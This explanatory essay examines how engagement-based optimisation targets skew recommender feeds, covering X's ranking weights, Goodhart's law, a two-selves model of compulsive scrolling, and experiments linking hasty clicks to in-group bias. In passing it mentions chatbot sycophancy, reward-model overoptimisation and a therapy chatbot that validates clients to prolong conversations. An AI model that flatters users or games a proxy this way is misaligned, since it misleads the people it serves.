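# Optimisation targets and algorithmic bias: what engagement metrics distort, and whether other targets do better

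## What does a recommender optimise, and what counts as a bias?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items a person sees, and in what order, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders fill the home pages of social networks, video sites, online shops and news apps. In 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) said its recommender had to pick a handful of posts for each user from roughly 500 million posted a day.

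The system needs a rule for choosing which handful to show. Engineers give it a quantity to maximise, called its optimisation target (or objective). On most major platforms, the target is predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Researchers and users have long suspected that this choice skews what people see, for instance towards angry posts or their own political side. To test this, we need to know something about how a target determines the order of posts. We also need to decide what an unskewed feed would look like, which is much harder.

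### How a feed is made

X is an unusually well-documented example. In August 2026 the company released its core ranking code and the weights it gives different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relayed the news from TechCrunch. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs exactly this code, but the general design is common across the industry.

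According to the notes to its code, X first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and uses a retrieval model to find others in the rest of the network. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August release, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after ranking and 35 are shown to the user. Retrieval draws on the user's recent interactions, so past behaviour shapes the feed before ranking begins.

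Next come the predictions. For every candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will like the post, and separately the probability of a reply, a repost, a copied link, a new follow and so on, about sixty predictions in all. Some of them concern things no author hopes for, such as a mute, a block or a report. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

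score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post, pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that u will take action k on i, and wₖ is the weight on that action. Posts with the highest scores go to the top.

A model that X trained on past behaviour produces the probabilities. Staff set the weights and change them often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Twitter's earlier code release left out the weights because the company kept them in a separate place for easy adjustment. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on a like had changed from 0.5 in August 2026 to 0.708 by December.

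In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of times it has happened. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that some readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score. If a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts 0.023 from the score, slightly less than the 0.025 that a 5% chance of a like adds.

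An invented example with three of the August weights shows how much the ranking depends on them. A user has three candidate posts: a friend's holiday photo, a guide to filing a tax return, and a stranger's insult to the party the user votes for.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of copying the link | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
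| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Tax guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Insult | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

With a reply weight of 5, the insult scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.23 and comes last, while the tax guide comes first. The insult passes the tax guide once the reply weight exceeds about 7.3, and at a weight of 20 it comes first by a wide margin. The user and all the forecasts are the same in both columns.

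X does raise the weight from 5 to 20, but only for original posts by people the user follows and who follow the user back. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a comment by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, that calls the change a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 to the base weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. If only the friend's photo gets the higher weight, the scores are 0.39, 0.30 and 0.23, and the photo ranks first. So each of the three posts can rank first, depending on a setting that doesn't affect how well the model predicts.

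X also adjusts the scores after the sum. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, which would lower the insult from 0.83 to 0.62 and still leave it ranked first. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third keeps about 44%. The weighted sum is the ranking's target, but the people who set the weights usually have a further aim, which is often retention. Platforms compare rankings in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users, and look for the version that keeps people coming back.

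### What engagement stands in for

Platforms can't directly observe how much a post is worth to its reader, but they can record engagement such as likes, so they use it as a proxy. Ziv Epstein, who led a 2026 study of X's feed, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that "Engagement is easy to measure".

The proxy assumes that what people do shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates its weakness with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more, or may hope that the host will move the chips away. A host who goes only by the level in the bowl will refill it in both cases, and will sometimes make matters worse. The same policy would do no harm with a bowl of salad. Behaviour is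 a good guide to only some wants, and the host cannot tell which ones from the bowl alone.

An alternative is to ask users what they want, which gives their stated preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected these by asking Twitter users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. In the example above, the 4% chance of an angry reply counts in the insult's favour, but the same user, if asked, might well say that they would rather not have seen it. Survey answers are still a proxy, though they have different errors from clicks. People misremember or give answers that make them look good, and some ask for more foreign news than they would ever read.

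### Biased compared with what?

Calling a feed biased means that it differs consistently, and in one direction, from some other feed taken as a baseline. Much of the disagreement about engagement ranking comes from people using different baselines.

Many of the disputed leanings concern groups. A user's in-group is the people who share a given trait with the user, such as race, religion or party, and the out-group is the people who do not. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. A feed can widen that gap by making users fonder of their own side or colder towards the other, and Milli and colleagues measured both effects.

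One possible standard is the feed that users would choose if someone asked them what they value, but the way of asking matters. Milli and colleagues asked about single posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave 715 American users of X an inventory of 19 basic values, including hedonism and humility, and compared their answers with the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The posts that X's ranking was more likely to amplify tended to clash with the users' stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured a feed by choosing values for it, and its order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feed. This is a weaker result than a clash, but one would expect a correlation if engagement tracked people's values well. The young adults in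 *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) tended to judge the feed as a whole, weighing the diversity and balance of its perspectives. Adding up ratings of single posts would miss that balance, since it depends on how the posts combine.

The followed accounts' posts are easier to identify. A reverse-chronological feed shows them newest first, without using predicted engagement. Comparing it with the ranked feed separates the effects of ranking from those of users' choice of accounts. This distinction matters in cases like YouTube's, where many people once suspected recommendations of leading viewers step by step to extreme political channels. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

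Still, users don't necessarily want to see everything posted by the accounts they follow. Milli and colleagues suggest that users may prefer the more emotional posts from those accounts but have no way to filter for them, in which case a ranking that promotes such posts would help them. The chronological standard also gives full weight to posts that interest nobody. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that in early 2023 the ranking reduced the visibility of posts with no likes by about 88%. This is a very large bias relative to the chronological feed, but probably few users would want it undone.

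A feed can also lean relative to what the whole network posts. This comparison is most useful for finding the cause of a lean. Epstein and colleagues found that Democrats got more provocative posts that clashed with their values than Republicans did. Epstein told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X overall, or that Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with. A count of what the whole network posts would help to distinguish between these explanations. The network average is less suitable as a standard for what any one person ought to see, because most posts on a large network are on subjects, or in languages, that are of no use to that person.

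Equal treatment of groups means comparing people, either as authors (do equally good posts by men and women reach equally many readers?) or as readers (does the ranking serve supporters of both parties equally well?). A company can write unequal treatment into its rules. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, although Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the increase in their reach could not be inferred from that multiplier. Unequal treatment can also arise when one formula applies to everyone but the groups behave differently. If Democrats reply more than Republicans do to posts that anger them, a high weight on replies will give Democrats an angrier feed.

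An invented user, Nadia, supports party A. Her ranked feed contains 20 political posts, 16 friendly to A and 4 friendly to party B. The accounts she follows post in the same proportion, so compared with them the ranking has added nothing. Posts across the whole network are split evenly, and compared with that split her feed has six too many from her own side. In a survey, Nadia says she would like 12 and 8, which makes the excess four. Tom, who supports B, follows mostly B accounts and gets 16 posts friendly to B and 4 friendly to A, so the ranking treats supporters of the two parties alike. Nadia's feed is therefore biased towards her own side if the standard is the network or her stated preference, but not if it is the accounts she follows or equal treatment of the two parties. The remedy also depends on the standard chosen. Forcing the feed to 10 and 10 would match the network, but it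 would override her choice of whom to follow and show her more posts friendly to B than she asked for.

Counting posts by party can miss other biases. Suppose the four B posts that reach Nadia are the rudest four that the B accounts she follows wrote that day. The party proportions still match, but the out-group posts she sees are ruder than those accounts' posts as a whole. Anyone claiming bias therefore has to name the trait being measured as well as the standard it is compared with.

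Researchers usually measure such a lean in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely values spread around their average, so that they can compare effects on different scales. Milli and colleagues report that engagement ranking made posts more partisan by 0.24 SD, so the average moved by about a quarter of the spread in the chronological feed. If the measure follows a bell curve, that is a move from the middle to roughly the 59th percentile.

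Five biases matter most in the argument over optimisation targets. The first is in-group bias, which means ranking in-group content above out-group content that the user values equally. The second is favouring hostile and emotional content, a charge that rests largely on comparing rankings with what the accounts a user follows posted. The third is overrepresentation, where a few prolific or provocative users fill far more of the feed than their share of the network's population. The fourth is unequal treatment of social groups, which is also a concern well outside social media, for example in software that selects patients for extra care or decides who sees a job advert. The fifth is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, which may result from training it on their ratings. A rating then plays the same role as a like in a feed, and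 the fair comparison is with the answer the user would have wanted after learning that the pleasant one was wrong.

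## Why does a good proxy become a bad one when it is maximised?

Likes and replies are a reasonable proxy because, across all the posts on a network, the ones people like are probably worth more to them, on average, than the ones they scroll past. The proxy becomes less reliable when a system searches thousands of posts for the highest scores. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, is more familiar in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

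*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest needs only some noise in the proxy.

### What noise does to the top of a ranking

Suppose every post has a true value to the user, and its score on the proxy is that value plus some noise. The noise has nothing to do with the value, and both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero. Then the expected value of a post that scores m is

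E[value | score = m] = m × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a post that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. The rest of its score is luck. Perhaps it went up when the user's friends happened to be online. A ranking by score picks out posts with high value and posts with lucky noise, in proportion to how much each of the two varies.

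Knowing the formula does little to improve the feed, because a platform could halve every score to correct its overestimates of value and the posts would stay in the same order. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team can correct its forecasts for the noise, but it still knows only the players' heights.

Noise of this kind also can't explain how a proxy turns bad. A post that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, while a post that scores 3 is worth 1.5. Posts are worth less to the user than their scores indicate, but stricter selection never leaves the user worse off.

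### Errors that reverse the ranking

In practice, stricter selection sometimes does leave people worse off. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a large reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and used these as proxies to choose among a language model's answers, in one test picking the best of up to 60,000. As selection got stricter, the large model's rating of the chosen answers rose at first and then fell. Independent, normally distributed noise would have produced a steady rise, so they concluded that either the noise was distributed differently or another mechanism was at work.

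Rare but very large errors would produce such a fall. In the example above, suppose that one post in 1,000 sets off a quarrel, which adds 10 to its score and nothing to its value. A pool of 3,000 candidates will contain about three of these posts. They take the top three places, but their average value is 0, the same as that of a random post. The posts just below them score between about 4 and 5 and are worth 2 to 2.5. Yet the quarrels only reduce the correlation between score and value over the whole pool from 0.71 to 0.69, so checking the proxy on a random sample of posts would reveal little wrong with it.

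El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a more general version. Score and value become negatively correlated among the top scores if the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the values. Under a power law, extremes are far more common than under a bell curve. The paper's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is safe only for choosing roughly the top half of the items, and that choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The X feed described earlier also selects about 1%, showing 35 posts from a pool of a few thousand.

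Errors may also depend on value, a possibility that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When both are normally distributed and value varies more than the error does, expected value still rises linearly with the score. But in their thick-tailed example, where the largest errors go to the items with the least value, raising the score pushes expected value towards its minimum. Which case describes engagement is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common thick-tailed errors are in real applications.

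The size of the errors also changes, because authors respond to the ranking. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how creators move towards topics and formats known to get engagement, for instance because they are sensational. Authors who notice that quarrels reach the top have a reason to start more of them, and then one post in 1,000 becomes one in 100. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In what they call the causal form, the people who set the target break the link between the proxy and the goal themselves, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.

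### From error to bias

The errors described so far are unrelated to who wrote the post. If they depend on the author's group, equally valuable posts from different groups get different scores, and the proxy is biased.

Suppose half of a user's candidate posts come from the in-group and half from the out-group, and the user values the two halves equally. Value and noise each have a variance of 1, as before, but in-group posts get an extra 0.5 added to their score because the user is quicker to like them. In-group posts make up 60% of those that score above 1, 69% of those above 3, and 74% of those above 4. A stricter cutoff therefore makes the feed more lopsided, even though the extra 0.5 and the user's behaviour stay the same. The user also loses value, because an in-group post that scores 3 is worth 1.25 on average, while an out-group post with the same score is worth 1.5.

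This problem also arises in other fields. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) points out that researchers often assume a proxy differs from the truth only by random noise. Its main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody observes every offence, so developers train the software on rearrests. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists earlier work on the error this introduces when Black and white defendants face different arrest rates. Even software that predicted rearrest perfectly would carry that error into its risk scores.

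Leaving the group out of the data may not help. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows for linear regression that if the proxy's error is correlated with any of the model's inputs, the predictions are distorted along those inputs. A feed with no data on a user's party can still pick up the extra 0.5 from the accounts the user follows. The usual fairness checks can also miss this distortion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes an employer who trains a model to predict performance reviews from CVs, then tests its fairness by comparing its predictions with other reviews. If the reviewers are biased, the model can pass the test because the test data contain the same bias.

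A new target closes the gap between groups only if its error does not depend on the group. Asking users what they want to see would remove the extra 0.5 that comes from quick likes. But some users may say they want more posts from the other party than they really value, because it sounds open-minded, and the feed would then lean towards the out-group.

Prediction errors add to errors in the target. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, models that learn from past interactions can undervalue items associated with minority users, niche interests or creators the system has rarely shown. They add that even perfect predictions would not spread attention fairly, because most attention goes to the top of the list. A tiny difference in score can therefore greatly change how many people see a post.

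### A user with two minds

One explanation for why errors in engagement metrics depend on the content is that people do not fully control what they click on. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions. Kleinberg and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model of a user scrolling through a feed.

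Their user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call this moreishness.
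- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested in more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. Then the interest runs out. If the last item has not hooked the impulsive self, the user leaves at once. Otherwise the user keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook. Averaged over all sessions, including those in which the user leaves at once, this second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items. They are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each one costs W in lost time. Adding up the phases gives

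expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may get stuck. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

In this example, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The third column of the table gives the utility when the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. In the last column, more moreish content is also somewhat better, with v = 2 + 0.8p.

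| Moreishness p | Items per session, if the user comes | Utility, v fixed at 2 | Utility, v rising with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.896 | 13.6 | user has quit | 0 |

With v fixed, every increase in p makes sessions longer and the user worse off. A platform that tracked only session length would see it double from 5 to 10 items, but the next small increase in p would make the user quit for good. This may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The paper proves that, in this case, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of the visit.

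The platform cannot detect the problem from session data, because better content has the same effect on the data. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions also grow from 5 to 10 items, but utility rises from 5 to 10. The spread of session lengths does not reveal the difference either, since p and q affect length in exactly the same way. With v = 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives the user a utility of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives 2. Both produce sessions of 6 items on average, with the same mix of short and long ones. Length also does not depend on v, so a platform could double the value of its content without seeing any change in the sessions of people who already come.

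Engagement sometimes tracks utility, however. In the last column of the table, utility and session length rise together until p reaches 0.5, then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Some field evidence fits this more favourable case. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings left consumers considerably better off than showing everyone the same bestsellers, though some gained much more than others.

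Content can also hold people for longer without being moreish, because it takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. In the model, this content has a higher q and a lower v, and it misleads the platform even if the user has no impulsive self.

In this model, bias can arise if a post's moreishness depends on which group it comes from. Suppose posts from a user's own party and from the other party are equally valuable, but the user reacts more impulsively to posts from one of them. Those posts will get more engagement, and a system that maximises engagement will favour them.

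A platform could use a modest amount of survey data to find out which case it is in. If p is larger than q, longer sessions leave users less satisfied beyond a certain length, whereas if q is larger, they leave users more satisfied. Counting how many users return also helps, because highly moreish content lengthens the sessions of those who stay but drives others away.

### Do the assumptions hold?

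The most important assumption is that the reflective self is the true one. Some psychologists doubt that there are two selves at all. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict when people will regret a session on social media, treats self-control as the outcome of a single calculation, in which people weigh in the moment the expected reward, the effort and what they would be giving up. The equations can still hold on this view, since p could just as well be the chance that people carry on when they will later wish they hadn't. But psychology can't settle whether the later judgement should take priority. Someone who means to read the news and watches football clips instead may regret it out of guilt, despite having thoroughly enjoyed the clips.

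*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that favours enrichment, meaning lasting benefit, over temptation, and suggests that users could choose at the outset between this and an engagement-based feed. It also finds that showing more options can do harm, because an extra item may be tempting but of little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If each video thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking a user's impulsive self, there is a 41% chance that at least one in a row of five will do so.

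The model also treats the items in a feed as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so it assumes that the tenth video is as moreish as the first, which is doubtful. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) found patterns of addiction in large-scale data on short-video users, and identified similar content as a main cause of fatigue. Habit would make p rise with use, and repetition would make the content less attractive. Kleinberg and colleagues worked out a version in which the value of each further item declines steadily, and found that users behave much as before. This version covers fatigue but not habit, which they list as a subject for later work.

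The feed in the model also does not respond to what the user does. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extended the model to users who know that the algorithm is learning from them and try to steer it. The reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, the impulsive self determines for how long, and the algorithm picks whatever is predicted to hold the user longest. Suppose a person wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting, and listens to ten tracks on average when played the singer and four when played calm music. The platform then has no reason to switch to calm music until the user rejects the singer's music more than 60% of the time.

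Users who refuse an item give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their interests, while the algorithm in effect aligns other users with its objective. The horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only shows the user dislikes an item, shortens it considerably. The model also applies to chatbots. Shirali's example is a therapy chatbot that keeps a conversation going with validating replies while the client's progress stalls. These results are theoretical and assume that the algorithm correctly infers users' strategies, so they don't show how many real users plan far enough ahead.

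Finally, the platform in the model aims only to make its users well off. Kleinberg and colleagues chose this assumption to show that good intentions are not enough, but real platforms earn money from people's time. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on the social platform TipTop that switched personalisation off for some users. Over a month, they spent 35% less time there than the control group, a drop of 2.5 hours from nearly 7, which reduced TipTop's advertising revenue. The study interprets the drop as a sign that users value the algorithm. In the two-selves model, though, sessions would also get shorter if the feed appealed less to the impulsive self. Better evidence that users value personalisation is that those without it went looking for content themselves, which takes some deliberate effort.

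So a platform can lose money by giving up engagement, even if some of that engagement is worthless to its users. The conflict may be smaller for a platform that can wait for results. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that shows several items at once, placing risky ones that could be very rewarding next to popular ones. Users' choices reveal when they have found something they love, and the popular items keep engagement up in the meantime. As the platform gives more weight to the future, this policy approaches the best possible result for both engagement and utility, although the system never measures utility directly.

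## How does a system learn a bias its users do not endorse?

The lopsided feed in the previous section depended on the assumption that people are quicker to like posts from their own group than those posts deserve. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason for this in *Automating Automaticity* and tested it on film choices and on Facebook. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so a system that learns from them may pick up prejudice that its users would reject on reflection. As Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues note in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), recommenders work as if errors in people's choices average out, but prejudice against one group would not.

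### A model of fast and slow clicks

Agan and colleagues write the probability of a click as

Pr(click) = logistic(u · (1 − b·g))

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into a probability. Here u is the item's value to the user, g is 1 for an out-group item and 0 for an in-group item, and b is the strength of the user's bias. The key assumption is that b is larger when people choose fast.

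| Value u | In-group item | Out-group item, b = 0.1 (slow) | Out-group item, b = 0.4 (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the user values all items equally but clicks the out-group item less often, and even less often when in a hurry. A system that ranks by clicks would put that item below the in-group item whether or not the user is in a hurry.

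The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Because b multiplies u, it penalises out-group items only when u is positive. When u is negative, a biased user under this formula clicks on out-group items more often than on in-group ones. Negative values are common, because people pass over most of what they see. Participants in the film experiments chose fewer than 20% of the films shown to them, which corresponds to a u of about −1.5. Subtracting the bias instead, as in logistic(u − b·g), gives the same figures for u = 1 and lowers the click rate of out-group items at every value of u. The argument still holds after this change, because it requires only that haste reduces clicks on out-group items more than on in-group ones.

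This explanation also does not depend on the disputed idea of two selves. Melnikoff (2025) challenges the view that automatic and deliberate responses rely on different kinds of process, but a single process could also produce more biased choices under time pressure.

A ranking system adds to users' own bias by applying some users' bias to others. It has to predict clicks on items nobody has clicked on yet, so it uses the average click rate for similar items and users. Suppose half of the users have a b of 0.4, the other half have no bias, and the system cannot tell them apart. For an out-group item with u = 1, it will predict a click rate of 0.69 for everyone, halfway between the biased users' 0.65 and the unbiased users' 0.73. The unbiased users then also get out-group items ranked below in-group items that they value just as much.

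### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested whether haste makes choices more biased by offering 981 Americans, recruited online, 42 films, three at a time. Each film came with a real review and an invented recommender, such as Meredith H. or Jamal F., whose name signalled a race and a gender. The names were assigned at random, so the quality of the films cannot explain a preference for one group's recommendations. Participants had to pick four films and received a link to watch one of them.

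Some participants, chosen at random, had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The others had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. One participant in this group called the timer "kind of scary". A recommender counted as in-group if their name matched the participant's race or gender.

Participants chose films recommended by out-group members about 18% of the time. They were more likely to choose a film if the recommender was in-group, by 1.4 percentage points among unhurried participants and 3.1 points among rushed ones. The paper's regression table gives slightly different figures, 0.9 and 3.0 points. By those figures, rushing increased the in-group preference by 2.1 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) of 1.0. An estimate two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be pure chance, but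 the true effect could be much smaller.

Next, Agan and colleagues trained two ranking algorithms, one on the choices of rushed participants and the other on those of unhurried ones. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each used ten inputs, including the film's rating, whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both the participant and the recommender. The training data covered 70% of the participants, and both algorithms then ranked films for the remaining 30%, so any difference between the rankings came from the training data.

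Agan and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 753 white men. The table shows how much in-group recommendations gained in each experiment, first in people's choices and then in the rankings.

| Experiment | Condition | In-group advantage in choices | In-group advantage in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 1.4 points | 1.0 slots |
| First | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 slots |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 slots |
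| Second | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 slots |

In the first experiment, rushed choices were more biased and so was the algorithm trained on them. In the second, neither group's choices showed a significant bias, but both algorithms did. (The paper describes the 0.5 points in the last row as a 12% advantage. On an out-group rate of 12.7%, it is about 4%. No later version seems to have corrected this, as EconPapers' *Details about Diag Davenport* still listed only the 2023 working paper in April 2026.)

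An algorithm can show a bias that is hard to see in the choices it learns from, because its predictions average out the randomness in those choices. Whether someone picks a film depends largely on things that no algorithm can predict, such as their mood, and this randomness hides a small difference between groups. Agan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which in-group items have a click rate one point higher. Differences that the algorithm can predict have a standard deviation of one point, and unpredictable ones have a standard deviation of five. In a random pair of one in-group and one out-group item, the in-group item has the higher actual click rate about 55% of the time, but the higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time. The gap between groups is one point in both cases, but it affects the ranking much more when there is less noise.

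But averaging does the same to a gap that arose by chance. If the true gap in this simulation were zero, the two groups' click rates would still differ a little in any sample, and a fitted model would turn that difference into a penalty for every item from one group. A standard significance test on the predictions would then find a gap about 70% of the time, because it treats the model as fixed and doesn't account for chance variation in the data used to fit it.

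This weakens the second experiment considerably, because each of its algorithms learned from about 270 people or fewer. The rushed men favoured the in-group slightly less than the unhurried men did, yet the algorithm trained on their choices was more biased. Chance patterns in the training data could have caused that difference. If so, the bias would still affect anyone who received the ranking, but it would not be evidence that haste had caused it. Training many algorithms on different samples of participants would show how much their bias varies by chance. The first experiment is better evidence, because haste changed the choices themselves.

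The definition of the in-group is also awkward in the second experiment. Agan and colleagues recruited only white men to make the groups easier to define. But a match on either race or gender counted as in-group, so about 85% of the recommendations these men saw were in-group, including those from Black men and white women. The out-group consisted of women with Black or Hispanic names.

A biased ranking can also make people's choices more biased. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films in a hurry from a list in either random order or the order produced by the second experiment's rushed algorithm. The algorithm placed in-group recommendations 8.3 slots higher, about as large a boost as it gave to films in the participant's favourite genre. With the random order, the in-group advantage in choices was 0.8 points, which could be chance. The algorithm's order increased it by 3.5 points.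 Agan and colleagues say out-group recommendations face a "double penalty", because people mostly look at the top of a list, so fewer see these recommendations, and those who do may be biased against them.

A larger repeat is under way or complete. The trial registration, Agan (2025), *Automating Automaticity*, describes two sets of 1,600 white men. The rushed half of one set has five minutes, as before, and the rushed half of the other has one minute. Five minutes may not have been much of a constraint, since rushed participants in the first experiment took 3.8 minutes on average, against 5.7 for the unhurried. The team added the one-minute version on 18 July 2025, four days after the planned start, according to the change log of the AEA RCT Registry (2025), so they may already have seen some data. Each set is large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size of the original effect.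 The registration lists no results.

### Two rankings on Facebook

If haste is the cause, a platform's rankings should be more biased where its users act faster. Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests friends. Adding a friend is a bigger step than reacting to a post in passing. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts on every measure, though the overall difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations.

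The audit ran from March to October 2020. In video calls of about an hour, 662 American users shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds. They rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while an interviewer noted the apparent race of its author. Authors of the same race as the user counted as in-group. 
Of these users, 436 rated how familiar each person in their friend suggestions was.

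News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race (in-group posts) 1.19 slots higher than out-group posts that the user wanted to see just as much (standard error 0.21). A post that the user wanted to see more by one standard deviation ranked 1.69 slots higher, so the in-group advantage was equivalent to about 0.7 standard deviations of stated preference. In-group posts in the least wanted quarter ranked above out-group posts in the next quarter up.

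The users' own ratings showed no such preference. In-group and out-group posts were spread almost evenly across the four quarters, so adjusting for stated preference hardly changes the unadjusted gap of 1.22 slots.

In People You May Know, out-group suggestions ranked 0.24 slots higher than in-group ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out an in-group advantage of more than 0.19 slots.

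Agan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, where the social divide is very different and they defined the groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim. News Feed ranked in-group posts 1.11 slots higher than out-group posts with the same stated preference. In People You May Know, the difference was 0.15 slots and not significant, though in this smaller sample it could be as large as 0.84.

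In the American audit, in-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the ten posts they had most recently liked, reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues see a double penalty here too, because the ranking favours the in-group more than users' stated preferences do, and users' behaviour favours it more than the ranking does.

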